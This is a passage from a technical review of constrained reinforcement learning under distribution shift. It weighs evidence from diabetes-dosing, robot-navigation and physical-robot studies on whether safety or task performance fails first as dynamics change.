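The claim that model errors are concentrated near unsafe states rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Few studies seem to report a dynamics model's error separately for safe and unsafe states. Ma and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues judge their methods mainly by return, cost and violations, which don't measure where the model was wrong. A policy could violate its safety limit because the model had a large error near unsafe states, because it had small errors everywhere, or because the planner failed to find a better policy.

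Cao and Bansal come closest, because they show how the ensemble's disagreement varies with position and how prediction error rises in the slippery zone. But they compare a changed region with an unchanged one. Their training data included collisions, so the error in the zone came from the change in dynamics and doesn't show what happens when unsafe data are scarce. Xue and colleagues' comparison with the better-informed version of FISOR separates safe states from unsafe ones, but it tests the final safety judgment rather than the predicted motion.

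A direct test would be simple in simulation, where crashes do no damage. Researchers could collect equal numbers of transitions far from any violation, a few steps before one and during one, and keep them all out of the training data. A random sample of 10,000 transitions might again contain only 50 unsafe ones. They could then report the model's error in each group and whether it overestimated or underestimated cost and reward. Repeating the test after a change in dynamics would show whether errors near violations also grow faster than errors elsewhere.

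### When the task is off the data too

The argument so far assumes that the agent earns its reward in states it knows well, which is often false. A cautious robot that has never driven faster than 1 m/s has data on neither skids at 2 m/s nor the quickest deliveries. If its motor overheats at high speed, the model will overestimate the return, and the robot may break down without hurting anyone.

High reward and high cost can also come from the same states. In Ma and colleagues' running task, a robot that moved at random had a return of −29 and a cost of 53, far below the limit of 152. Its data therefore contained almost no fast running, which both earns reward and breaks the cost limit. A model trained on such data could be equally wrong about reward and cost.

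Sometimes the agent has more data on danger than on success. In the racing task, a random driver skidded in about 159 of 1,000 steps and earned a return of only 4, compared with 22 for CAP after training. If skidding steps and other steps were equally noisy, the standard error for skidding steps would be only 2.3 times as large. CAP starts from random driving, so a lack of skids in the data can't have been its main problem early on.

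PROCO normally uses imagined runs only to estimate safety. When Xue and colleagues also used them to estimate reward and train the policy, safety remained high but reward fell significantly. They attribute the drop to errors that accumulated in the imagined runs.

Penalties for uncertainty also contribute to this, because they apply to every unfamiliar state, including the rewarding ones. With $\kappa$ fixed at 10, the agents in Ma and colleagues' harder tasks were so cautious that they hardly learned them. Whether safety or task performance fails first therefore depends partly on how the agent treats uncertainty. If the model is wrong about an unfamiliar shortcut, an agent without a penalty may take it and crash, while an agent with a large penalty will avoid it and arrive late, even if the shortcut was safe.

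## Simulation experiments that test constrained agents in changed environments

The most direct way to test whether safety or task performance fails first is to train an agent in one simulated environment, freeze its policy and run it in a different one, recording reward and constraint violations in both. In simulation, the experimenters know exactly what they changed, and crashes do no damage. Knight and Achiam (2020) studied an early version of this problem in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted an agent to learn a general, safe policy in a low-stakes environment and keep satisfying its safety constraints in a more complex, high-stakes one.

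Later studies usually also propose a remedy, such as a filter that blocks dangerous actions. A successful remedy shows that a failure was avoidable, but not whether safety failures are more common than task failures. The ordinary constrained agents used for comparison in these studies are more useful for answering that question.

### One training patient and nine new ones

The diabetes benchmark of Kwon and colleagues has the most complete figures. It covers three kinds of treatment (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one) and three age groups. For each of the nine combinations, Kwon and colleagues trained each of eight algorithms on a single virtual patient, patient 1. Training lasted five million five-minute steps, or more than 47 years of simulated time, in one-day episodes. They then ran the frozen policies on patients 2 to 10, who absorb food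 and respond to insulin differently. The agent's inputs include glucose readings, recent meals and remaining insulin, but not the patient's underlying physiology.

All eight algorithms trained policies under a cost limit. Some, such as PPO-Lag, penalize cost during training. Others, such as CPO (constrained policy optimization), restrict or correct each policy update to keep the estimated cost within the limit. Kwon and colleagues report two clinical measures instead of return and cost return. Time in range is the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is zero at about 112 mg/dL, about 8 at either end of that range, and about 22 at 50 or 250 mg/dL, so extreme readings count heavily.

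| Algorithm | Time in range, patient 1 → new patients | Change in time out of range | Risk index, patient 1 → new patients | Change in risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% → 76.7% | +83% | 4.09 → 5.72 | +40% |
| CUP | 89.4% → 77.7% | +110% | 3.27 → 5.88 | +80% |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% → 75.4% | +106% | 3.50 → 6.27 | +79% |
| CRPO | 84.9% → 74.5% | +69% | 4.12 → 6.14 | +49% |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% → 75.2% | +69% | 4.07 → 6.23 | +53% |
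| RCPO | 83.0% → 74.1% | +52% | 4.70 → 6.40 | +36% |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% → 74.4% | +49% | 4.80 → 6.60 | +38% |
| PCPO | 36.7% → 38.8% | −3% | 20.34 → 19.97 | −2% |

For CPO, time in range fell by 12% in relative terms, the risk index rose by 40% and time out of range rose by 83%. All three percentages are calculated from the same glucose readings, so the larger ones aren't evidence that safety declined more than task performance.

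CUP and FOCOPS had the highest time in range in training on patient 1, but also the largest drops. All seven competent algorithms ended up between 74% and 78%, so part of CUP and FOCOPS's advantage seems to have been specific to patient 1. The figures are averages over only three training runs, so small differences between algorithms mean little, but the drop is consistent.

PCPO, a relative of CPO, failed in training, keeping patient 1 in range only 37% of the time. Its slight improvement on new patients doesn't show that it generalizes well, because its performance had little room to fall. The claim is about agents that start out safe and competent, so the average should exclude PCPO. Including it would reduce the average loss of time in range from 10.4 percentage points to 8.8.

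The new patients might also have been harder to treat than patient 1 under any policy. No agent trained on them directly, so the experiments don't show exactly how well their glucose could be controlled, but a shield that Kwon and colleagues tested gives a rough estimate. The shield predicts the glucose levels that would follow the actions a policy favors, and discourages actions that lead toward dangerous levels. It raised CPO's time in range for type 2 patients with pumps from 81.5% to 95.1%, so much better control was possible for at least those patients.

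### Time in range as the task and as the safety limit

Kwon and colleagues treat both measures as safety requirements, such as a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. On average, the seven competent algorithms met both requirements with patient 1 and missed both with the new patients. But good glucose control is also the purpose of the treatment, so these results could equally be interpreted as a decline in task performance.

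The reward and cost functions overlap in the same way. Both use one formula for clinical risk, which adds points for low glucose, high glucose and worrying trends. The cost of a step is 0.35 times this risk. The main part of the reward is how much an action is forecast to reduce that risk over the next two hours, compared with doing nothing. Smaller terms discourage unnecessary injections and meals. So a well-timed dose of insulin raises the reward and lowers the cost, whereas a delivery robot often has to give up speed to avoid a collision.

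The reward is measured against doing nothing, so the agent has more to gain when a new patient's glucose would climb very high without treatment. Its return could rise even though this patient ends the day in a worse state than patient 1 did. A table of returns and cost returns might then have shown a failure of safety alone, only because the new patients needed more treatment.

The training limit is also much looser than the clinical requirements. Kwon and colleagues set it at 100 for a one-day episode of 288 steps. By their cost formula, ignoring discounting, a patient whose glucose stayed at 229 mg/dL all day would incur a cost of about 99. The agent would meet its limit even though the patient spent no time in range and had a risk index of about 18. The clinical figures therefore don't show whether any agent exceeded its training limit.

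The simulator also prevents some of the worst actions. It blocks insulin when measured glucose is below 70, allows at most eight doses a day and enforces a gap between them. These rules apply to every patient and limit the harm a bad policy can do, so the benchmark may understate how dangerous the agents' own recommendations became.

Measuring high and low glucose separately would better distinguish task performance from safety. Glucose tends to run high in untreated diabetes, so time above 180 mg/dL would show whether the treatment works, while time below 70 would show how often the agent gives too much insulin. If time above 180 stayed the same and time below 70 tripled, one could fairly say that safety had failed first. The split is imperfect because high glucose is also harmful, but the two measures could move independently.

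### One-day training and seven-day tests

An appendix to the paper gives seven days as the episode length for results on the training patient, patient 1, too. This seems to apply to the main comparison. If so, the decline comes from the change of patient alone, and the effect of longer episodes remains unknown because both sides of the comparison use them. If the figures for patient 1 came from one-day episodes instead, the comparison would be hard to interpret.

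Episode length would matter more if the study reported cost returns. Time in range and the risk index are averages over time, so a policy that performs equally well every day has the same values after a day as after a week. A cost return is a sum, so it grows as costs accumulate. An agent that incurs a cost of 20 a day is below a limit of 100 after one day but exceeds it after seven, with a total of 140, even though it has become no less safe. For a fair comparison, the limit would have to increase with episode length.

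### Unfamiliar gravity, friction and mass

Reward and cost are easier to tell apart in the navigation tasks of Safety-Gymnasium. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) used two simulated robots and four tasks, such as pushing an object or reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied from episode to episode. In training, these parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7, apparently as multiples of their normal values. In the test, they were between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and the scenes contained more obstacles.

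The agents' cost limit was zero, so even rare contact with a hazard was a violation. The ordinary constrained algorithms already differed widely in training, even though they received the true physical parameters as inputs. PPO-Lag tended to earn high returns at a higher cost. CUP could do the tasks but often exceeded the cost limit. CPO and Saute, a method that tracks how much of its safety budget remains, kept costs low but often gave up so much reward that they did poorly on several tasks.

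In the new conditions, CPO and Saute again had low costs and low returns, while the results of the other algorithms varied widely. CPO and Saute's returns had often been poor before anything changed, so the shift may not have caused their failure at the task. PPO-Lag and CUP aren't clear cases of the opposite outcome either, because they were already exceeding the cost limit in training. Testing whether task performance or compliance with the limit fails first requires agents that are competent and within their limit at the start, and a limit of zero seems to have ruled out most of the candidates.

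The extra obstacles can increase collisions even if the robot handles unfamiliar physics perfectly, and can also block its way to the goal. Access to the true parameters may not have helped much in the test, because a network that has never received a friction value above 1.7 has to extrapolate when it receives 2.3.

The study's remedy is a shield that estimates the current physics from the robot's recent movements. When the robot is near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, allows a margin for prediction error and picks one of the safest. Combined with a training method that discourages unsafe actions, it came close to the desired mix of high return and few safety violations in all four tasks. This suggests that the other agents' poor results were avoidable, and that an agent with some way to adapt can keep its competence and much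 of its safety in unfamiliar conditions.

### When the shift leaves the hazards alone

The risk to safety also depends on which part of the dynamics changes. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) builds on earlier work in which an agent trains where violations are acceptable and then moves to the real world. That transfer is safe as long as the new environment preserves the dynamics relevant to safety. For example, a delivery robot could run late in a building with slower elevators without becoming more dangerous, as long as its brakes and the people around it behave as before.

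Zubia and colleagues drop this condition because differences between the two environments are inevitable in most practical applications and can lead to safety violations. They first make the agent robust in the controlled environment, then prove that it transfers safely under what they call a mild assumption. The agents in their experiments remained safe after the transfer. Because these agents were protected, the result doesn't show how often ordinary agents fail. The condition they drop still describes a class of shifts in which safety should outlast task performance.

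### Simulators that are optimistic on purpose

Dejavu is Tangri and Calliess's method of checking a new policy against data from an older, safe policy. To test it, they paired each simulated "production" environment, which stood in for the real one, with a training simulator designed to underestimate cost, and they set the cost limits so that the constraint would bind. This combination should produce violations, according to the earlier argument about policies with no room for error.

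The three tasks were:

- A running robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost for every step above 3.21 m/s. In production, its motors are 10–30% stronger than in the simulator, its body is up to 10% lighter and its joints have up to 20% less damping.
- A simple robot that can only turn and move forward or backward has to reach a goal while avoiding 16 hazard regions. In production, its motors are also 10–30% stronger, and each command takes effect one step late.
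- An agent crosses a frozen lake and incurs a cost for each icy tile it visits. Its moves succeed half the time in the simulator but only 30–40% of the time in production.

For the running robot, the direction of the shift nearly determines whether safety or task performance fails. Stronger motors and a lighter body should raise both return and cost, as in the earlier example of a motor that responds more strongly than the simulated one, so only safety fails. On the lake, failed moves can both delay the agent and put it on icy tiles, so task performance may suffer too.

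Dejavu met its safety target in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods, across 20 training runs per task. But the comparison doesn't include an ordinary constrained agent trained in the simulator and then moved straight into production. CPO, the only ordinary constrained algorithm tested, learned directly in the production environment. It earned the most reward but frequently exceeded the cost limit, even though nothing had changed between its training and its use. A violation in a transfer experiment therefore isn't necessarily a failure to generalize, since some algorithms exceed their limits even in the environment where they trained.

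The appendix contains two indirect clues about an ordinary agent. One comes from SPiDR, a method in the comparison that adds a penalty for uncertainty to domain randomization. When tuning the size of this penalty for the two robot tasks, Tangri and Calliess also tried zero, which leaves domain randomization alone. They picked the settings with the fewest unsafe runs, then the one with the highest reward among them, and chose a penalty weight of 0.1 for both tasks. With no penalty, SPiDR must therefore have been unsafe in more runs or have earned less reward. The former seems more likely, because removing a penalty that encourages caution usually increases reward. However, each setting had only three runs, and the paper does not report their results.

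The other clue is that the safe starting policies for the two robots trained in simulation under much stricter limits than those that applied in production (0.5 instead of 5 for the running robot and 1 instead of 8 for the goal-reaching one). Tangri and Calliess chose these limits after testing candidates in the worst conditions that production could contain. Their choice suggests that they expected cost to rise a lot, though it doesn't prove that a policy trained at the ordinary limit would have broken that limit.

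The proof behind Dejavu's guarantee assumes that recorded actions never need more than a certain weight to represent the new policy. In practice, the method caps the weights, which can make an unsafe policy look safer than it is. A check that equals 1 when the cap has no effect averaged 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the goal-reaching one and 0.98 on the lake. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover these runs, and the evidence that they were safe comes from the costs measured afterward.

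### Sorting the results into the four outcomes

The comparison requires an ordinary agent that is safe and competent at the start, with separate task and safety results before and after the change. Few of these experiments provide all of this. The table sorts the available results for ordinary agents and adds PPO-Lag from Wu and colleagues' city-street simulations. For the diabetes agents, time in range counts as task performance, and a risk index above 5 counts as a safety failure.

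| Agents | Task after the change | Safety after the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, seven algorithms, task floor at 90% of the training value | Below the floor | Risk index above 5 | Both fail |
| Diabetes, the same seven, task floor at 85% | Above the floor | Risk index above 5 | Only safety fails |
| Diabetes, PCPO | Already poor in training | Already poor in training | Not a valid test |
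| Unfamiliar physics, CPO and Saute | Low return, often low in training too | Low cost rate | Only the task fails, or not a valid test |
| Unfamiliar physics, other algorithms | Varied widely | Varied widely | Unclear |
| City streets, PPO-Lag, static obstacles | Success stayed at 60% | Cost rose but stayed within the limit | Both hold |
| City streets, PPO-Lag, moving obstacles | Success fell from 17% to 8% | Cost rose but stayed within the limit | Only the task fails |

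The first two rows describe identical behavior. On the new patients, the seven algorithms kept between 85.6% and 89.9% of their original time in range. Someone could therefore report seven cases in which only safety failed by setting the floor at 85%, or none by setting it at 90%.

The table has no case in which a clearly separate task measure held up while safety failed. This isn't strong evidence against the claim, because the street simulations had a loose cost limit, the navigation agents often performed poorly from the start, and the experiments with binding limits and optimistic simulators left out the ordinary agent that would have been most informative. But these simulations can't establish the claim either. They show that training under a limit doesn't guarantee safety in new conditions, but not that task performance would have held up longer.

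### Why published tests favor failures of safety

Researchers who propose a safety remedy need to test it where ordinary agents become unsafe after a shift, because otherwise the remedy has nothing to improve. The best demonstration is a setting in which ordinary agents keep a high return but break the safety limit, because the remedy can then restore safety without also having to improve task performance.

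This choice can lead a reader who counts outcomes across papers to conclude that safety is far more fragile than task competence, even when the two fail equally often. Suppose that, across 100 possible shifts, both hold in 40, only safety fails in 20, only task competence fails in 20, and both fail in 20. Someone with a safety remedy would test it on some of the 40 shifts in which safety fails. Only safety fails in half of those, and none are cases in which only task competence fails.

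These studies show signs of such choices. Tangri and Calliess say that their simulators are optimistic and their limits binding. Kwon and colleagues added obstacles to their navigation tests to stress generalization. Slides about the diabetes benchmark by Kwon and colleagues report that the constraints no longer held for new patients, "as we expected". SPiDR, by As and colleagues, is presented as an answer to domain randomization's tendency toward unsafe behavior. These choices are proper, because a safety method has to be tested where constraints are likely to fail, but such tests don't show how often constraints fail under distribution shift in general.

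Research on ordinary reinforcement learning has the opposite bias. Kwon and colleagues point out that studies of generalization mostly measure reward. Those that set no cost limit can record task failures but not constraint violations, so counting their outcomes would suggest that only task competence fails. Combining the two literatures wouldn't fix this, because the ratio of task failures to constraint violations would depend on how many papers of each kind exist.

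Choosing which shifts to test affects estimates of how often agents fail more than it affects the evidence that they can fail. If an agent breaks its safety limit in a carefully chosen simulator, an engineer who expects similar conditions should still take that failure seriously. Researchers can also correctly measure how a particular shift affects a particular agent, even if they picked the shift to get a dramatic result.

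A fairer experiment would choose the shifts before anyone saw the results and include changes in both directions. For the running robot, the motors would be weaker than the simulated ones as often as stronger, and the bodies heavier as often as lighter. The designers would train ordinary agents to a binding limit, check that they were competent, and report every shift, including those in which nothing went wrong. Studies that mainly introduce a simulator, such as Wu and colleagues' study of street simulations, have less reason to look for safety failures. PPO-Lag stayed within its limit in both of that study's tests, but the limit was loose, and one such study is too little to estimate the size of the selection effect.

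## Which fails first as the shift grows

Testing an agent at only one size of shift often can't show whether its safety or its task performance failed first, because both may already have failed. To find the order, experimenters have to increase the shift in steps and measure both at each step.

### Reading two curves

Suppose engineers test a trained delivery robot on sidewalks with less and less grip. They want it to complete at least 80% of its deliveries, and its cost limit is 1. In this invented example, the results are:

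| Grip lost | Deliveries completed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 93% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 90% | 1.10 |
| 30% | 78% | 1.50 |
| 40% | 55% | 1.90 |

If we draw straight lines between the measurements, cost passes its limit when the robot has lost 15% of its grip, and deliveries drop below 80% when it has lost about 28%. So $\delta_C$ is 15, $\delta_J$ is about 28, and safety fails first. A study that tested only the 10% step would correctly find that safety and task performance both held, one that tested only 20% would correctly find that only safety failed, and one that tested only 40% would correctly find that both failed.

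Both curves are plotted against loss of grip, so we can compare where they cross their thresholds without converting lost reward into added cost. This avoids much of the difficulty of comparing the two. Plotting them against braking distance instead would move both crossing points but keep their order. The order can still change with the thresholds. With a task floor of 92%, the task would fail at a grip loss of about 13%, just before safety.

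The standard error of a crossing point is roughly the standard error of the curve divided by its slope. Near the limit, cost rises by 0.02 for each percentage point of grip lost, so a standard error of 0.1 in average cost gives $\delta_C$ a standard error of about 5 points. With 100 deliveries per step, $\delta_J$ has a standard error of about 3 points. The 13-point gap between them is a little over twice its standard error, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that safety failed first.

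Safety violations can also rise and then fall as the shift grows. A robot that is losing its grip on the floor may skid into people more often at first, then less often once it slips too much to reach them. A study that tested only severe shifts would miss the range in which the robot was dangerous.

### Sweeps of length and density

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) reports an early set of graded tests on five simulated tasks. One is swinging up a pole on a cart, and the other four are walking and running with a two-legged and a four-legged robot. Each episode has 1,000 steps, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and a cost of 0 or 1, and the cost limit is 100. After training, Queeney and Benosman changed the pole's length by up to 25% in either direction, the two-legged robot's torso length by up to two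 thirds, or the four-legged robot's torso density by up to half.

They plot total reward and total cost against the changed parameter. They mark the cost limit with a line but don't mark a minimum acceptable reward. Their summary figures combine all the steps. The table reports return and cost relative to those of the standard constrained agent in the same test environments.

| Training method | Policies within the limit | Return | Cost |
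|---|---|---|---|
| Standard constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, risk-averse | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, risk-neutral | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

RAMU, the paper's own method, trains the agent in one environment but accounts for the possibility that each movement could have been up to 20% larger or smaller. Its risk-averse version gives more weight to the worse possibilities. Adversarial training lets an opponent choose 5% of the agent's actions to drive up cost.

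The standard agents broke the limit in almost half of the tests, but this could happen even if safety isn't especially fragile. Their algorithm, CRPO, raises reward when its estimate of cost is within the limit and lowers cost when it isn't, so the policy tends to end up close to the limit. There, shifts that are equally likely to raise or lower cost cause a violation about half the time. The match with 51% may be a coincidence.

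The choice of constraints probably also made safety more likely to fail first. Queeney and Benosman picked the strictest cost definition under which the constrained agent still earned as much return as an unconstrained one or, in the two running tasks, came closest to doing so. Return therefore started near its maximum, well above any sensible minimum, while cost could rise only slightly before exceeding its limit.

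The standard agents also seem to have lost some competence. Agents trained with domain randomization earned 14% more on average in the same environments, so the standard agents earned perhaps 12% less than they could have. If success required at least 90% of the attainable return, many of them might have failed at the task too. Part of this difference may have existed before any parameter changed.

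Domain randomization helped little when it varied the pole's mass or the ground's friction instead of the parameter that changed in the test. Compliance rose by four percentage points and return by 2%.

### Newer benchmarks with adjustable shifts

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) lets researchers disturb an agent's observations, actions or rewards, as well as the robot's body, and includes safety tasks. The size of the disturbance can significantly affect how algorithms compare, according to the paper. In one setting, the length of a robot's torso rises and falls by 0.1 in a sine wave. Because an average over the wave combines results from every deviation up to 0.1, it can't show whether return or cost crossed its threshold at a smaller deviation.

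*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) randomly varies gravity for a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a standard deviation of about 5% of normal gravity at one level and 20% at the other. The agents train at both levels, so their learning curves show whether they can handle the stronger variation after training on it. Testing whether safety or task performance fails first would require training an agent at the lower level, freezing it, and running it at the higher one.

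*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It simulates a car merging onto a highway under three conditions: stable traffic, kinds of change the agent has seen, and kinds it hasn't. Traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise can all vary. The paper's method, LILAC+, tightens its constraints when it predicts riskier conditions. It had fewer violations than agents with fixed constraints or none, and its reward remained competitive.

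This suggests the other agents' main problem was safety rather than reward. But an unseen change isn't necessarily larger than a familiar one, so the three conditions don't form a scale of increasing shift. Tomashevskiy says that results from one driving task don't establish safety in other domains.

### Moving the goal and the obstacles

In-context reinforcement learning trains a network that receives the agent's earlier episodes as part of its input. In a new environment, the agent's behavior can then improve from one episode to the next while the network's parameters stay frozen. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) added a cost limit to this training and tested whether the agents could adapt safely.

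Their simplest environment is a 9-by-9 grid with, for example, 25 obstacles. The agent starts in the center and knows only its own position. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it steps on an obstacle. If $D$ is a cell's distance from the center, the probability of an obstacle there is proportional to

$$e^{-0.5D}\ \text{in training}\quad\text{and}\quad e^{0.5D}\ \text{in testing}.$$

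Goals follow the same pattern. By these formulas, the average goal is 2.7 cells from the start in training and 4.1 cells in testing.

Moeini and colleagues found that, across 16 test tasks on a grid, agents trained by trial and error earned more reward and incurred less safety cost as they gained experience. These agents did the same in two versions with simulated robots, but agents trained to imitate recorded learning histories succeeded only on the grid. When the researchers cut the imitators' grid data to 5%, those agents behaved randomly in unfamiliar rooms, so the training had given them neither competence nor safety there.

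These tests use only one size of shift, and their curves run over successive episodes, so they can show whether safety or task performance recovers first, but not which fails first as the shift grows. Some early constraint violations are unavoidable because the agent can locate obstacles only by stepping on them.

Researchers could easily run a graded version by keeping the trained agent and replacing the exponent in the test formula with $kD$. Setting $k=-0.5$ would reproduce the training rooms, $k=0$ would spread goals and obstacles evenly, and $k=0.5$ would reproduce the published test. Measuring return and cost at each value of $k$, both in the first episode and after some experience, would give the two curves.

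Earlier work that measured only reward gives some reason to doubt that competence is robust. Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to adapt to new tasks, but Moeini and colleagues describe generalization without parameter updates as weak in the older literature. Most of these agents identify a similar training task and act as if they were still in it.

They also argue that some later successes may be due to easy tests. If training goals lie on the black squares of a chessboard and test goals on the white ones, the agent may be able to reach the test goals by combining routes it already knows. Its competence can then look more robust than it would be for goals outside the training area.

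### Safe because it does too little

An agent that can no longer do its task may keep its cost low because it never reaches the hazard. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has an example without distribution shift. In a simulated swimming task with a speed limit, three of four algorithms met the cost limit, but their normalized returns were −0.02, 0.05 and 0.06. The fourth had a return of 0.38 and a cost of about twice the limit.

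If a shift left a competent swimmer in that condition, its task performance would fail while its safety measure improved. Engineers could reasonably call the result safe, but it wouldn't show that the agent had learned to control its speed. Compliance doesn't always require a low return, however. On a walking robot, two of the algorithms had returns of 0.77 and 0.78 with almost no cost.

Caution can produce the same pattern. LILAC+ divides the remaining cost budget by the number of remaining steps, then lowers the result if it predicts high risk or conditions that change faster than the agent can adapt. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps left, the allowance starts at 0.1 per step. If high risk and rapid change together cut this to a third, a merge with an expected cost of 0.05 is forbidden, although it would be allowed in calm traffic.

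If waiting adds no risk, the allowance rises as fewer steps remain, and the car can merge after 34 steps. If the gap in traffic has closed by then, the car may not merge at all. As predicted risk grows, a rule like this can make the task fail before safety does, which may be what the designers want.

Queeney and Benosman found a similar trade-off when they adjusted RAMU's caution. Allowing for movements up to 40% larger or smaller than expected, instead of 20%, made the running robots meet the cost limit more reliably but reduced their reward. Adversarial training also made agents conservative in the two running tasks. With enough caution, an agent could fall below its reward floor before conditions changed.

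### When one event ends the episode

Some tasks end at the first serious failure, so the same event lowers the return and counts as a safety violation. In one version of the cart task in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, letting the pole tilt more than 12 degrees before step 450 ends the episode and adds a penalty of 10 to the cost, whose threshold is 2. A walking robot that falls over also fails at the task and breaches safety at the same time.

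The two curves are then tied together. Suppose the agent earns one point per step for up to $T$ steps, and each step has a probability $h$ of ending the episode with a violation. The probability of a violation and the expected return are

$$P=1-(1-h)^T\quad\text{and}\quad J=\frac{1-(1-h)^T}{h}.$$

With $T=450$, a growing risk has these effects:

| Risk per step | Episodes with a violation | Share of the maximum return |
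|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 20% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 36% | 81% |
| 1% | 99% | 22% |

At first, the return falls by about half a percentage point for each percentage point that violations rise, because an episode that ends at a random moment still earns half of its reward on average. With a floor of 90% on the return, the task fails when about 19% of episodes end in a violation. Safety fails first if the designers tolerate fewer violations than that, and otherwise the task does, so the order in such a task depends only on the thresholds.

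When an episode ends at the goal, a loss of competence can also raise the safety cost. In the grid of Moeini and colleagues, a competent agent reaches the goal in a few steps, but one that can't find it wanders for all 30. If the wandering agent lands on cells at random and 25 of the 81 contain obstacles, its average cost is about 9, compared with about 1 for a random four-step trip. Task competence and safety can therefore fail together even if the agent has become no more likely to hit an obstacle on any given step.

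### What determines the order

Slack matters most directly. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, if dynamics and cost change smoothly with conditions, a shift of size $s$ keeps the probability of a violation below

$$p_0+Ls,$$

where $p_0$ is the probability before the shift and $L$ measures sensitivity. If designers tolerate a probability of $p_{\max}$, the guarantee lasts until $s=(p_{\max}-p_0)/L$. Twice the slack gives twice the guaranteed distance.

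To predict the order, we also need the slopes. Let return start at $J_0$ and fall by $m$ per unit of shift, with a floor of $f$, and let cost start at $C_0$ and rise by $k$ per unit, with a limit of $d$. As long as both curves are roughly straight, safety fails first if

$$\frac{d-C_0}{k}<\frac{J_0-f}{m}.$$

In the invented grip test, the first step gives $k=0.01$ and $m=0.1$. From these values, the formula predicts that cost will reach its limit at a grip loss of 20% and that deliveries will reach their floor at an impossible 140%. The order is right, but the formula greatly overestimates how much grip loss competence can withstand, because deliveries collapse after the 20% step. A small drop in return under a mild shift is therefore weak evidence that task performance will hold up under a severe one.

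The order also depends on whether reward and cost come from the same states. Suppose a robot earns reward and incurs cost only while running fast. If a heavier body reduces the time it spends running fast by 20%, both return and cost fall by 20%, so the task may fail but safety can't. Stronger motors raise both, as in the earlier examples, so only safety can fail. The task and safety can't fail together in this case, but they can when reward and cost come from different states.

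Which fails first also depends on how far hazards are from the route. Suppose a delivery robot succeeds if it ends up within half a meter of the door, and a bench stands beside its path. As grip worsens, the robot's sideways error, normally distributed around the path, grows. For simplicity, this example assumes the error is the same at the bench and at the door. More than 5% of deliveries miss the door once the standard deviation exceeds 0.26 meters. If the near edge of the bench is 1.5 meters from the path, the collision rate doesn't pass 5% until the standard deviation reaches 0.91 meters, so the task fails first. If the edge is 0.3 meters from the path, the collision rate passes 5% at a standard deviation of 0.18 meters, so safety fails first. The order switches when the edge is about 0.42 meters from the path.

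Moving the hazards can therefore make an incompetent agent safer. In the grid of Moeini and colleagues, about a quarter of obstacle placements would fall on the eight cells around the start under the training formula, but only about 3% would under the test formula. An agent that never left those cells would probably incur less cost in the unfamiliar rooms than in the familiar ones, but it would almost never reach the goal.

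## Trials on physical robots

A physical robot differs from its simulator by a fixed but unknown amount, so engineers can't increase the shift step by step to see whether safety or task performance fails first. They can still measure task return and safety cost in simulation and on the robot, but few studies do this for an ordinary constrained agent. One that does is by As and colleagues, who made the comparison on two robots while testing their own method, SPiDR.

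### A penalty for disagreement

SPiDR builds on domain randomization, which applies the cost limit to an average over many simulators. If $\xi$ stands for the physical parameters of one simulator, the earlier bound on real cost becomes

$$C_{p^*}(\pi)\le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)\big].$$

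As before, $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real dynamics.

Even very accurate simulators can produce an unsafe policy. In an example by As and colleagues, an agent chooses once between two actions. Either may lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step; otherwise the agent receives neither. Suppose the bolder action leads to that state 51% of the time in every simulator and 52% in reality, and the other action 50% and 51%. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$ and a cost limit of 50.49, training picks the bolder action, whose expected cost in simulation exactly meets the limit. In reality its expected cost is 51.48, which exceeds the limit. Its expected return rises by the same amount, so the policy violates the safety constraint while doing better at the task.

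SPiDR avoids this by training on a higher cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\max_{\xi}D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^*)(s,a).$$

The penalized cost return in simulation is never lower than the real cost return, so a policy that keeps it within $d$ is safe on the real robot. This assumes that such a policy exists. Nobody can calculate the penalty without knowing the real dynamics $p^*$, however, so the practical algorithm uses $\eta\,v(s,a)$ instead, where $\eta$ is a weight that the engineers choose and

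$$v(s,a)=\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

At each step, SPiDR tries the same action in $n$ randomized simulators, and $s'_{i,j}$ is coordinate $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$. If a delivery robot rolls gently, simulators with different tire grip might predict positions within a centimeter of one another. If it brakes hard, the positions might differ by ten centimeters. Because $v$ is a variance, the penalty for hard braking would be about 100 times as large.

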